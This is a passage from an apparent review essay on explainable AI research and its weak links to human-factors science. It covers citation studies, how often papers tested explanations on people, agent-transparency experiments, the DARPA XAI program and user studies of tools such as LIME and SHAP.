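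The new work on interpretable machine learning was poorly connected to older work on expert systems and case-based reasoning. Methods developed in the 2000s for explaining classifiers were closer to the expert systems work than the newer papers were. Abdul and colleagues suggested that the old techniques might be obsolete, that the new papers might address different problems, or that their authors might have neglected earlier research. The map doesn't show which explanation is right, but it suggests that new XAI authors overlooked AI's own earlier work on explanation as well as human factors.

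Abdul and colleagues also used software to find recurring topics in the papers' abstracts and in the paragraphs containing the citations. Researchers who worked on recommender systems and on devices that sense their surroundings strongly emphasized testing with real users. Researchers in interpretable machine learning and algorithmic fairness appeared to validate their work mainly on commonly available datasets. This judgement is based on the prominent topics, not on a count of experiments.

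XAI was not unusual in citing a neighbouring field less than one would expect. HCI's cluster on interaction design also lay far from cognitive psychology, which Abdul and colleagues found curious because HCI regularly borrows from other disciplines. They suggested that designers might be missing useful knowledge, or that psychology's theories might be of little practical use to them.

None of the clusters Abdul and colleagues describe is about supervisory control, cockpit automation or situation awareness. The closest topic is trust, for which they cite a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues of why people rely on automation. They also cite two of Norman's books on design. Human factors may be nearly absent more because of how Abdul and colleagues chose the core papers than because XAI researchers ignored the field.

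For the 2018 review "Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems", Abdul and colleagues picked 104 papers from their own knowledge and found another 261 by searching for keywords such as "interpretable", "black box" and "scrutable". They then cut the total to 289. They did not search for terms such as "observability", "situation awareness" and "supervisory control". They did search for "transparency", which could have led them to some human-factors work but also brought in papers on computer networks that they had to remove. When a topic they expected was missing, such as causal explanation or the psychology of explanation, they went back to the core set. They listed philosophy and information retrieval among the fields they had yet to analyse, but not human factors.

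A field with few or no core papers cannot form a cluster, however often XAI authors cite it. The absence therefore reflects what these HCI researchers expected to find more than what XAI papers cited. The boundary between HCI and human factors is also uncertain. Mueller and colleagues, whose team included human-factors researchers, described the paper by Abdul and colleagues as a research agenda "from the human factors perspective". If HCI papers count as human factors, the gap between the two literatures is much smaller.

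### What XAI papers cite

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) comes closest to a direct count. It collected about 5,200 XAI papers published by the end of 2022, and their references. Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research, labels each paper by field, and Jacovi used these labels to list the psychology papers that XAI papers in computer science cite most.

*Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse* ranked tenth, with 0.4% of these papers' citations to psychology. This 1997 human-factors classic by Parasuraman and Riley is about why people rely on automation too much or too little. The citations were spread over so many works that even the most cited one, on the structure and function of explanations, received only 1.0%, as did a study of how explanations affect trust and reliance in clinical decision support. So by 2022 XAI authors were citing at least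 some research on reliance, and the Parasuraman and Riley paper was not far behind the most cited work on explanation.

These figures still do not show how often XAI papers cite human factors. Jacovi's data have no human-factors category, so a cockpit study could appear under psychology, engineering or computer science. The labels are also unreliable, since one of the ten "psychology" papers is about attributing a deep neural network's output to its inputs. And a citation may be only a passing mention.

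Jacovi also measured collaboration between fields, assigning each author to the field of most of their papers. The share of XAI papers with authors from at least two fields has grown, if one treats 2016 as an outlier. That suggests XAI researchers have become less isolated, but it doesn't show whether they work more with human-factors specialists, who would be counted as psychologists, engineers or computer scientists.

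Nobody seems to have published a direct count of how often XAI papers cite human-factors research. The claim that the two literatures developed apart therefore rests on indirect evidence, mainly weak links to neighbouring fields and the scarcity of tests with people. Someone could do the count fairly easily, because Jacovi has released a collection of XAI papers. They would need to match the papers' references against a list of human-factors journals and conferences, and decide how to separate human factors from HCI.

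### How often researchers tested on people

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found that 22% of the papers included a user study. Of those studies, 23% involved domain experts in a real application, which Doshi-Velez and Kim called application-grounded evaluation. About 16 papers, or 5% of the total, therefore included this kind of evaluation.

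A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable. Over the period, this share fell and the share with some quantitative evaluation rose slightly, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%. Researchers were evaluating their explanations more carefully, but mostly with computed scores instead of tests with people.

Some explainable AI researchers had reasons not to rely on user studies. Nauta and colleagues report the argument that such studies favour simple explanations that match what people already expect. Suppose a model recognises dogs by the grass behind them. Viewers will probably prefer a saliency map that highlights the dog's head to one that highlights the grass, although the grass map is correct about the model. A computed test can catch this error, which viewers will miss if they only rate how convincing the map looks.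 But the test doesn't show whether the map helps anyone make better decisions, which is what a human-factors researcher would want to know.

The 22% figure applies to new methods presented at twelve mainstream AI and data conferences. These did not include CHI, the main HCI conference, where someone with a large user study might prefer to publish. Nauta and colleagues also did not examine appendices, so they may have missed some experiments.

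Suh and colleagues found a far lower figure. With the help of a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a research database, and found 18,254 papers with terms related to explainable AI in the title or abstract. A second search found 253 of these that also had terms related to testing with people. They read the 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128 of the rest had evaluated a method with people. That is 0.7% of the 18,254 papers, the figure behind their title.

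The second search probably accounts for much of the difference. To pass it, a title or abstract had to contain "human", "human-subject", "user" or "end-user", followed almost immediately by a word such as "experiment", "test", "trial", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so the common phrase "user study" did not count. The search would also have missed any paper that described its experiment only in the main text.

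The 0.7% figure is correct only if none of the other 18,001 papers tested anything on people. If one in twenty of them had, the true share would be about 5.6%. Suh and colleagues anticipated this kind of objection and replied that even a tenfold error would raise the figure to only 7%. But the error could be larger, since the rate Nauta and colleagues found is about thirty times 0.7%.

The two groups also counted different papers. Nauta and colleagues included only papers that introduced a method, while the Scopus search also picked up papers that used explanations for other purposes, such as scientific discovery, where a user study may be unnecessary. Suh and colleagues think such papers are a small minority, but they did not read the 18,001 papers to check. The share for XAI as a whole may well be lower than 22%, but 0.7% is almost certainly an undercount.

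Two smaller samples gave somewhat higher shares. Miller and colleagues' four out of 14 is 29%. Suh and colleagues also cite a review by Wells and Bednarz of explainable reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. Eight of the 25 papers in that review, or 32%, had user testing. With so few papers, both figures are consistent with Nauta and colleagues' 22%, which is the best available estimate for new methods.

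Suh and colleagues' findings about the papers they read are more reliable than their headline claim. Of the 237 on-topic papers, 109 had no evaluation with people, although the wording of their abstracts suggested one. Some authors argued that their system was explainable by design and needed no test, while others compared their system's output with labels that people had supplied earlier. Of the 128 papers with an evaluation, 13 did not report the number of participants, and in many the researchers asked participants little more than whether they found the system explainable. In 2019, Mueller and colleagues had urged XAI researchers to describe their participants, instructions and procedures as experimental psychologists do.

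### Agent transparency, the parallel work

While XAI researchers were developing methods such as LIME, human-factors researchers were studying a closely related problem they called agent transparency. They asked what an automated agent should show its operator about its plans, reasons and expected outcomes. In 2013 Lyons described several dimensions of transparency. One concerned teamwork, and meant that operators should be able to tell which tasks are their own, which are the machine's and which are shared.

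*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, proposed a model with three levels. The levels are based on the three parts of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection. The table applies them to the survey drone from the earlier example, using invented messages.

| Level | What the agent shows | What the drone might display |
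|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its current state, goals and plans | Landing aborted; climbing to 20 metres to hover |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the constraints it considered | Gusts of 12 metres a second, too strong for a safe landing |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes, the chance of success and any uncertainty | Second attempt in two minutes, likely to succeed; wind reading uncertain |

LIME's weights provide only part of the information at level 2. The drone's operator also lacked most of the information at the other two levels. Sanneman and Shah's similar framework for XAI came eight years later.

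Mercado and colleagues tested the model in a 2016 experiment, which *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes along with several related ones. College students worked with a simulated agent that planned how to defend a base with a group of unmanned vehicles. The agent suggested vehicles and routes, and the student reviewed the plans and chose one. Some of the agent's recommendations were wrong. The experimenters compared three displays. The first showed only the basic plan, the second added the agent's reasoning, and the third also added its predictions and their uncertainty.

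The students performed best with the fullest display. They were also best at relying on the agent appropriately, accepting its recommendation when it was correct and rejecting it when it was not. They took no longer to respond and did not report a higher workload. Stowers and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a slightly different interface and added uncertainty information separately. Performance was again highest with all the information and workload did not rise, but people took longer to respond. That delay could cancel the benefit for an operator with four seconds to stop a landing.

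More information did not always improve people's decisions. Wright and colleagues had people guide a convoy with help from an agent, RoboLeader, that sometimes recommended changing route. One version only announced the recommendation, a second added a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and a third also stated how old the information was. When participants knew little about the alternative route, the reason alone made them less likely to accept bad advice and improved their choice of route. Adding the information's age removed this benefit, perhaps because people found it hard to interpret. Participants also reported more trust in the two versions that led to worse decisions, so an XAI researcher who measured only trust would have picked the wrong design.

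Mercado's experiment and LIME's came out in the same year, and both tested whether extra information helps a person judge a machine's output. Mercado and colleagues had participants make repeated decisions in a simulated mission and measured response time, workload and whether participants were right to accept the agent's advice, which LIME did not attempt. But the agent was a simulation they could configure as they liked, so they did not have to extract reasons from an opaque model, as LIME did. Human-factors researchers therefore had a better idea of what to show people and how to test it, but they did not have a finished solution that XAI researchers could have adopted.

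Some of the work was closer still. In 2014 Helldin and colleagues studied people who identified targets with the help of an automated classifier. Showing them the classifier's uncertainty and the accuracy of its sensors improved their trust and their classifications, but slowed them down and raised their workload. In 2015 Zhou and Chen found that showing operators how a machine-learning algorithm worked helped them monitor it. Human-factors researchers also noticed XAI early. The 2018 review of these experiments was accepted in April 2017, and its introduction cites the explainable AI program that DARPA had announced in August 2016.

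## The DARPA explainable AI program, 2016 to 2021

DARPA's program complicates the claim that explainable AI developed apart from human factors. The agency named end users as its target, paid psychologists to advise the developers and required experiments with people. But it organised the work around machine-learning techniques, and the psychologists started at the same time as the developers they were meant to advise.

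### What DARPA asked for

David Gunning, the program's manager at DARPA, briefed possible bidders on 11 August 2016. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, defined the target as an end user who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions and needs to understand the reasons for them. His slides list six questions this user might ask the system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" They resemble the pilots' questions from the 1990s, except that none is about what the system is doing now.

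Gunning expected to fund about 8 to 12 teams to build what he called explainable learners. Each team would combine a machine-learning group with an HCI group and deliver a model and an interface to explain it. At $800,000 to $2 million a year each, these teams would cost $6.4 million to $24 million a year in total. One further team, probably from universities, would study the psychology of explanation. Gunning described its work as primarily theoretical, and his slides list no budget for it.

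The psychology team was to summarise existing theories of explanation, advise the developers and the evaluator, and then turn the theories into a computational model that would predict how good and how effective an explanation was. A working model would have let developers discard poor explanations before running experiments. The team also had to check the model's predictions against the developers' test results itself, because the government's evaluator would not.

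In his slides, Gunning asked for HCI "in the broadest sense", which for him included cognitive science and mental models, and for psychological theories about how explanations help people reason and learn. HCI and psychology are the neighbouring fields most easily confused with human factors, which the slides do not mention by name. Nothing in the plan required bidders to know the research on cockpits and control rooms.

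### A chart without data

One chart in the briefing explains much of how DARPA organised the program. It plots the accuracy of learning techniques against their explainability. Deep learning is the most accurate and the least explainable, and decision trees are the reverse. DARPA wanted new techniques that would be more explainable and still perform well. Gunning marked the explainability axis "notional", meaning that the positions along it were illustrative, not measured.

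He proposed three strategies for improving on existing techniques. Developers could modify deep networks to learn features people recognise, use models with a more structured or causal form from the start, or probe a finished model from outside and infer a simpler one that behaves similarly. Gunning and Aha later gave LIME as an example of the third. DARPA used these strategies to sort the techniques it funded.

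The chart shows explainability as a property of the technique, the same for every user and task. But a list of rules may help a loan clerk who has ten minutes to read it and be useless to a drone operator who has four seconds. Gunning and Aha clearly knew this, as they wrote that measuring explainability automatically would be convenient, but that the real test was how much the explanations helped people, which required psychological experiments. The program therefore sorted the teams' work by the explainability of the technique, but judged it by how well the explanations served their users.

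### Explanations after the mission

Gunning set two kinds of challenge problem. In one, data analytics, an analyst searches a huge collection of images, video and text for items of interest. The system might pick out a clip of two trucks being loaded and explain its choice, and the analyst decides whether to report it, pursue it or dismiss it as a false alarm.

In the autonomy problem, an operator directs autonomous systems, such as simulated drones, through a series of missions. The systems explain their behaviour in an after-action review, a military training practice in which people go over what was supposed to happen, what did happen and why. The operator then decides which tasks to delegate to the systems in future.

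In Sheridan's terms, an explanation given after a mission helps the supervisor learn from that mission and plan the next, but it doesn't help with monitoring or intervening. An operator who learns in a review that a drone misjudges gusts can keep it away from windy sites the following week, but the explanation comes too late to stop a bad landing. Observability during the mission was therefore largely outside the problem DARPA set.

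Gunning's list of possible measures included whether users could predict how to intervene. That would show whether they knew how, but not whether they could use that knowledge in time, which some of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied had failed to do.

Waiting until afterwards had a practical reason. One developer team, at the company Charles River Analytics, concluded that its AI agents were too complex to explain in real time. The task DARPA chose, deciding what to delegate, is a real problem for supervisors, but it left out the part of supervision that human-factors researchers had studied most closely.

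### The psychologists' model

The program began in May 2017 with 11 developer teams. Five worked only on data analytics, three only on autonomy and three on both. Raytheon BBN's team, for example, built a system that answered questions about pictures and might explain that an object was a bicycle because it had two wheels and handlebars. The Palo Alto Research Center's team worked on a simulated drone and planned to have drone operators and analysts evaluate its explanations.

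The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition led the psychology team. Clancey, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, lists its members as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and himself. Klein and Hoffman had helped write the ten challenges for automated team players, and Clancey had found how little MYCIN's explanations helped students. Mueller and colleagues describe the team's background as human factors psychology and cognitive systems engineering. DARPA had asked for experts on the psychology of explanation, and the team's members also knew the research on operators.

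The team reviewed the literature and collected cases in which people gave or received explanations of complex systems. It also drew up a model of what an explanation should do for a user, which Gunning and Aha published in 2019. The table lists the model's main steps, with the survey drone as an invented example.

| Step in the model | How to test it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user receives an explanation | Compare it with criteria for a good explanation; ask whether the user is satisfied | The operator reads that gusts caused the aborted landing |
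| The explanation changes the user's mental model | Test the user's understanding | The operator can predict when the drone will abort |
| A better mental model improves performance | Measure results on the task | More of the operator's missions succeed |
| Early trust or mistrust gives way to appropriate trust and reliance | Check when the user relies on the system | The operator delegates sheltered sites and handles exposed ones by hand |

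The model was useful mainly because it separated outcomes that XAI researchers often conflated. A user can like an explanation and learn nothing from it, or understand the system better and still do the task badly. Wright's convoy experiment had shown why the distinction matters, since participants reported more trust in the versions that led to worse decisions.

The Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the program and, with the psychologists' help, prepared a template for the developers' experiments. The template divided participants into four groups. Three would use the new system, either with explanations turned off, with an explanation for every decision, or with only part of each explanation. The fourth, a control group, would use a leading system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the new system with and without explanations would isolate their effect. Comparing the new system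 without explanations to the control would show whether developers had given up any performance to make the system explainable. The partial explanations would help identify which elements mattered.

The psychologists later criticized the model. In *Increasing the Value of XAI for Users* (2023), Hoffman, Miller and colleagues, including all four members of the team, wrote that it took a "computer science point of view", in which the machine generates an explanation and delivers it, ideally to good effect. They called this "spoon feeding". The cases they had collected showed that people try to work out a system for themselves, whatever they are told about it. They proposed another model in which the user's own explanations and performance keep changing each other.

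They did not reject the old model completely. They described it as a plan for what to measure and when, and credited it with drawing attention to the difference between explaining one decision and explaining how a whole system works. The psychologists' most visible contribution was therefore a measurement plan suited to a program that delivered explanations, and it did not lead developers to ask whether delivering them was the right approach.

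### Theory arrived late

The timetable limited the psychologists' influence. Bidders had to describe their machine-learning methods and interface approach in their proposals, before there was a psychology team to consult. The developers started building as soon as the program began, while the psychologists had six months to deliver an interim report on theories of explanation and a year to deliver the final one. Even if the final report arrived on time, the developers had only a few months to use it before their first evaluations in the autumn of 2018.

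Mueller and colleagues released their long literature review in February 2019, after those evaluations. The team had already published several essays in 2017 and 2018 and was advising the developers on how to test their systems. By then, however, each developer had chosen what kind of explanation to build. Advice on testing could still change the experiments, but a finding that users needed something quite different would have been hard to act on.

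Two parts of the plan also changed between the 2016 briefing and the 2019 account.

| | Gunning's plan, 2016 | Gunning and Aha's account, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The psychology team's main product | A computational model of explanation after 24 months, with software at the end | A theoretical model, which the team would refine and test |
| The developers' tests in the second phase | Common problems set by the evaluator | Problems selected by the developers and the evaluator |

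The team worked on a computational model of explanation, and Mueller presented this work to mathematical psychologists in *Development of a computational model of explanation to support Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. But Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program: A Retrospective*, conceded that such a model had proved "a bridge too far". Developers therefore had no quick way to predict whether an explanation would help, and had to test it on people.

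In its testing with people, the DARPA program was an exception to the separation between explainable AI and human-factors science. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues report about 12,700 participants in the program's user studies. Most explainable AI researchers did far less user testing, and Nauta and colleagues found that most papers on new methods included no user study.

About 10,800 of the participants, or 85%, took part without an experimenter to guide them. This arrangement works well for short tasks, such as guessing how a system will label a picture, but is much less suitable for learning how someone supervises a complicated system over several hours. That is why Sarter and Woods had wanted experienced practitioners and realistic tasks.

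DARPA also dropped the common test problems, so each team tested its own system on its own task. The experiments can show that an explanation helped the people who were tested, but their results can't be used to rank the 11 approaches. If one team's users improved more than another's, the reason might be a better explanation, an easier task or a weaker baseline.

### What helped people find an agent's mistakes

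Oregon State University's team ran some of the program's most informative experiments. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues built a simple strategy game in which an AI agent, trained by reinforcement learning with points as the reward, chose which of four areas to attack. The 124 participants were mostly students, and none had studied computer science or taken a course in AI.

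The researchers compared four displays. One group saw only the game. Another also saw saliency maps, which highlighted the objects that most affected the agent's estimates. A third saw bars that divided the agent's expected future score into parts, such as points for destroying an enemy fort or penalties for damaging a friendly one. The fourth saw both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack, saw what it did, and then received their group's explanation, if it had one. At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored their answers.

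Participants who saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than those who saw neither. The bars seemed to help more than the maps. Only eight participants noticed that the agent wrongly expected penalties for hurting its own side, and all eight had seen the bars. But participants who saw the maps were more likely to notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die.

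The results for prediction were less encouraging. Success varied greatly between decisions, and no group appeared to improve during the session. A supervisor needs to know what a machine will do next, so a better description of its general method is only a partial success.

Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) describe the team's next step in *From "No Clear Winner" to an Effective XAI Process*. They wondered whether people had trouble forming a coherent picture of the agent because it had no coherent picture of its own world. They therefore built an agent that played a version of the strategy game StarCraft II and predicted the results of its possible moves several steps ahead. Its explanations showed these predictions, which is close to the third level of Chen and colleagues' transparency model. In a small comparison, 11 people who saw these explanations used them in 48 statements about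 the agent's reasoning, compared with 20 such statements from 11 people whose agent did not look ahead.

While watching these participants, the researchers noticed a different problem, which was that people had to make sense of the agent and also invent a method for doing so. The team borrowed the after-action review, a method the US Army had devised in the mid-1970s. At regular points, participants wrote down what they thought should happen next, watched the game, described what had happened and why, and considered what they would change.

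The team then compared people who followed this procedure with people who received the same explanations without it. Both groups looked for flaws in the agent's reasoning, and the researchers had a list of ten. Those with the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems, compared with 6.3 for the others. Prompting people with questions would naturally make them write more, but a larger share of this group's reports were also correct, and they found more of the ten flaws.

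Both groups had the same explanations, so the improvement came from what people did with them. Dodge and colleagues concluded that learning from an explanation is a form of education, and that researchers should not treat explanations as objects to hand over. The psychology team had reached much the same view from its collection of cases.

### Learning when to use an unreliable agent

The team from Charles River Analytics and its university partners began with Amidar, an Atari game from the 1980s in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. Their agent seemed clever because it would approach an enemy and turn into a side street at the last moment. But the researchers could not produce a sensible explanation of its choices, and eventually suspected the agent instead of their method. They removed some enemies, moved the player and marked parts of the board as already visited,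 and the agent's score collapsed each time.

Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, concluded that the agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations. They compared it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so and has no idea what he would do in a different scene. Better knowledge of operators would not have solved this problem, because an explanation that attributed the agent's moves to sensible reasoning would have been false.

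To explain how far people could trust a game-playing agent, Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a display that compared the current game with the agent's training and showed how the agent would score if the board changed slightly. Among the eighteen participants, those who had the display rated the system significantly higher for acceptance than those who did not (4.02 out of 5, compared with 2.67). However, the acceptance questions were mostly about whether the interface helped people understand the agent, and the comparison group's interface gave no explanations.

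The average trust rating was 3.32 with the display and 2.60 without it. The abstract calls this increase significant, but the reported p-value is .058, just above the usual .05 threshold. Judging by the figures, the test was also one-sided, and a two-sided test would give about .12. People were only slightly better at predicting how the agent would perform with the display. More trust in such a brittle agent is not obviously an improvement, and human-factors researchers would want to know whether people trusted it in the right situations.

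The team's final study came much closer to answering that question. Participants played a small StarCraft II game in which two groups of five soldiers defended a base against waves of enemies. Players could control both groups or hand one to an AI. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues designed the AI to fail in about a third of the waves, under specific conditions. In one version, it stopped attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers.

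The researchers measured how well participants played alone, with the AI before any explanation, and with the AI after studying explanations of recorded games. Participants' understanding and performance both improved after the explanations. They got better at choosing when to use the AI, and often worked around its faults while it was active, for example by positioning their own soldiers to draw enemies out of the bottom left.

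This is good evidence that explanations can teach appropriate reliance. But the help went beyond an algorithm's output, because an experimenter guided participants through the interface, had them read explanations aloud and showed them contrasting examples of success and failure. The AI's faults also followed rules simple enough to state in a sentence, which may not be true of a real system's failures.

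Even with this help, participants still held wrong ideas about the AI. Some saw a few failures and dismissed it as terrible. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no person would fail that way. Many described the agent in human terms, as scared or overwhelmed. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues suggested that a simpler, more consistent but less capable AI might make a better partner. Bainbridge had argued for a similar trade-off in 1983.

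### Human factors inside the program

The similarity may be more than coincidence. According to Gunning and Aha, the Charles River team based its interface on design principles from cognitive systems engineering and HCI. The team's 2021 paper also cites a well-known review of trust in automation from the journal *Human Factors*. Gunning had a master's degree in cognitive psychology. David Aha, an AI researcher, led the evaluation team at the Naval Research Laboratory in 2019, and Eric Vorm, a cognitive systems engineer, led it later.

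People from human factors helped design the experiments, ran the evaluation and influenced at least one of the systems, so DARPA did not neglect the field. But they had much less say in what the teams set out to build, because DARPA had asked for new learning techniques and the developers had proposed them before the psychologists began work.

In their retrospective on the program, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues called for XAI researchers to make more use of human factors. Vorm came from that field, but Gunning and Matt Turek, who also co-wrote the paper, had both led the program.

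The psychology team was less satisfied. In 2021 Mueller and colleagues wrote that the lessons of psychological research "remain overshadowed by algorithm-centered approaches to XAI". They complained that developers across XAI often began with an untested assumption about what makes a good explanation, wrote an algorithm to produce it, and never checked whether it helped anyone. The complaint about testing fits DARPA's own teams poorly, since they had tested their systems on thousands of people. The later criticism of "spoon feeding" applies to the program more directly. Mueller and colleagues thought it understandable that many developers did not know the methods of human-centred design.

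## The argument that researchers built explanations for themselves

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg argued that the papers on their reading list drew so little on research about people because AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves. They took the idea from *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, in which Alan Cooper blames much poorly designed software on leaving design decisions to programmers instead of interaction designers. Programmers, he argues, design for people like themselves. Miller and colleagues called their use of Cooper's title tongue-in-cheek but thought the parallel was real. They included themselves in the criticism, which they directed at "most of us as AI researchers".

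They did not set the argument out formally, but it seems to run like this:

1. Researchers who design explanations rely on their own intuition about what makes a good one.
2. They differ from the intended users in what they know and what they want an explanation for.
3. Their explanations will therefore suit the designers better than the users.
4. Researchers should therefore base explanations on behavioural science and test them on people.

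The researchers could have learned from behavioural science that people who ask why something happened usually have an alternative in mind. Miller and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who opens a window. "Because he was hot" doesn't help someone who wonders why he didn't turn on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain either action. The drone operator in the earlier example might likewise ask why the drone should abort instead of waiting a few seconds for the gust to pass. LIME's weights compare each reading only with its usual value, so they do not address that question.

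Martens, Shmueli and colleagues repeated the charge in 2026. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, they write that much XAI research is arguably driven more by researchers' interests than by the needs of applications. They base this on long experience, not on a new count of papers. Martens helped develop counterfactual explanations, a popular kind that tells people what would have changed the outcome, so the criticism also comes from inside the field.

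### Defining a good explanation and then computing it

Martens and colleagues observe that researchers tend to define the importance of an input in some way and then develop an algorithm to calculate it, which fits the claim about intuition. Saliency maps and LIME each use such a definition. In SHAP, a widely used method from 2017, importance is an approximate Shapley value, which comes from a game-theory rule for dividing a payoff fairly among players.

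Such a choice may matter little to a user, as the drone's landing score shows. To find the Shapley value for gusts, one switches the three readings from their usual to their measured values, one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the rise in the score when the gust reading changes. The score rises by 0.54 in three of the six orders and by 0.45 in the other three, so the value is 0.495. The Shapley values for the obstacle score and the drift are 0.225 and 0.09. LIME's weights for the three readings were 0.48, 0.21 and 0.09.

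The Shapley values add up to exactly 0.81, the difference between the drone's score of 0.91 and the 0.10 it would get if all three readings were usual. LIME's weights add up to 0.78. A researcher could reasonably prefer Shapley values because their sum matches the difference exactly, and could establish this property without meeting a drone operator, but it doesn't help an operator who has four seconds to stop a landing.

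LIME's inventors did run experiments with people, and about a fifth of the papers on new methods that Nauta and colleagues reviewed also included such experiments. A method also has to exist before anyone can test it on users, so it would be unreasonable to blame researchers for inventing it first. Miller and colleagues accepted this and did not want a behavioural experiment in every paper. They considered proxy studies, which replace people doing the real task with a computed score or a simpler task, a valid way to evaluate explanations, especially at an early stage.

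This division of labour works if somebody eventually does the tests. People did some of them, but often after the methods were already in wide use. SHAP was about three years old when researchers published a careful study of how data scientists used it.

### Developers as users

The claim that designers differ from users is often false, and developers who build a debugging tool for other developers are not neglecting their users. Martens and colleagues list AI researchers and data scientists among the people who need explanations, for example to debug models, choose inputs and improve training data. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) lists better debugging as one benefit of a mental model that matches how the system behaves. LIME's test with wolves and huskies was a small exercise in debugging.

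Such a tool should then at least work for developers. In 2020, Kaur, Nori and colleagues examined whether two popular tools did in *Interpreting Interpretability*. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, and built those problems into a census dataset and the questions about it. They then watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model trained on this data. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model, an interpretable model that adds up a separate curve for each input, so that a person can inspect each curve separately.

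In one of the planted problems, the researchers changed the age to 38 for a tenth of the people who earned more than $50,000, which created an artificial jump in the model's predictions at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong. Only one noticed another problem, that the data used three names for federal employees. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One of them looked at the jump at age 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another assumed that a publicly available tool must be doing something right.

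Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Some saw the real charts, and others saw charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. Those who saw the rearranged charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they were about as confident in the explanations as the others and about as willing to deploy the model. Across the whole survey, roughly two thirds rated the model as more ready than not.

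Neither part of the study had a group without a tool, so it is unclear whether the tools helped more than they misled. People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately and with less effort than SHAP users read theirs, which suggests that better design can help. More experienced participants were also less easily misled.

These results fit poorly with the inmates argument. If researchers had built explanations that suited themselves, their close colleagues should have found them easy to use. Perhaps the tools suit only people who know the mathematics as well as the inventors do. A simpler possibility is that researchers can't reliably judge by intuition what even their own peers will understand.

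### Transparent models and a strange apartment

Researchers' intuitions are easiest to check when they write down their expectations before an experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, for four experiments in which 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

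The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Four groups used a model that took into account either two or eight facts about each apartment, and they saw either how it calculated the price or only the result. A fifth group had no model. All the versions gave the same predictions on the apartments used in the main comparisons, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

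The researchers expected people who saw the workings of the small model to be best at predicting its output, and they were. They also expected these people to follow its advice on ordinary apartments more closely than people with the large hidden model followed theirs. Following the advice would have been sensible because the model was more accurate than they were, but the researchers found no significant difference between the two groups.

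The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers had invented it to exploit a weakness in the model, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not use the number of bedrooms, so the model's price was much too high. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not predicted which groups would correct this price better, because they saw reasons both ways. People who saw the model's workings stayed closer to the bad price than people who did not. In the second experiment, 750 new participants saw prices closer to the American average, and the results were much the same.

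Bainbridge had wanted people to be able to follow a machine's method. People could follow this model's method well enough to predict its output, but this did not help them catch its mistake. Some of the pilots Sarter and Woods studied had likewise failed to use what they knew.

The likely cause was too much information. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model, and those who then saw its workings corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the researchers added a note to some screens saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the workings almost disappeared. A warning about the drone model's wind limit might likewise help its operator more than a set of weights.

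### Explanations compared with a confidence score

Earlier experiments had often found that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these experiments had usually been much more accurate than the participants, so anything that made people follow it more often would raise their scores. In one earlier study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, which was still less than the AI's 87% on its own.

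Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. One group worked alone. Another saw the AI's answer and how confident it was. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For some of the review groups, this explanation was a set of words highlighted by LIME. About 100 people completed each version of each task.

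On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Adding LIME's highlights made no significant difference, with accuracy at 88%. Explanations also produced no significant gain on the other two tasks.

The averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could see those mistakes for themselves, and may have learned to be more sceptical.

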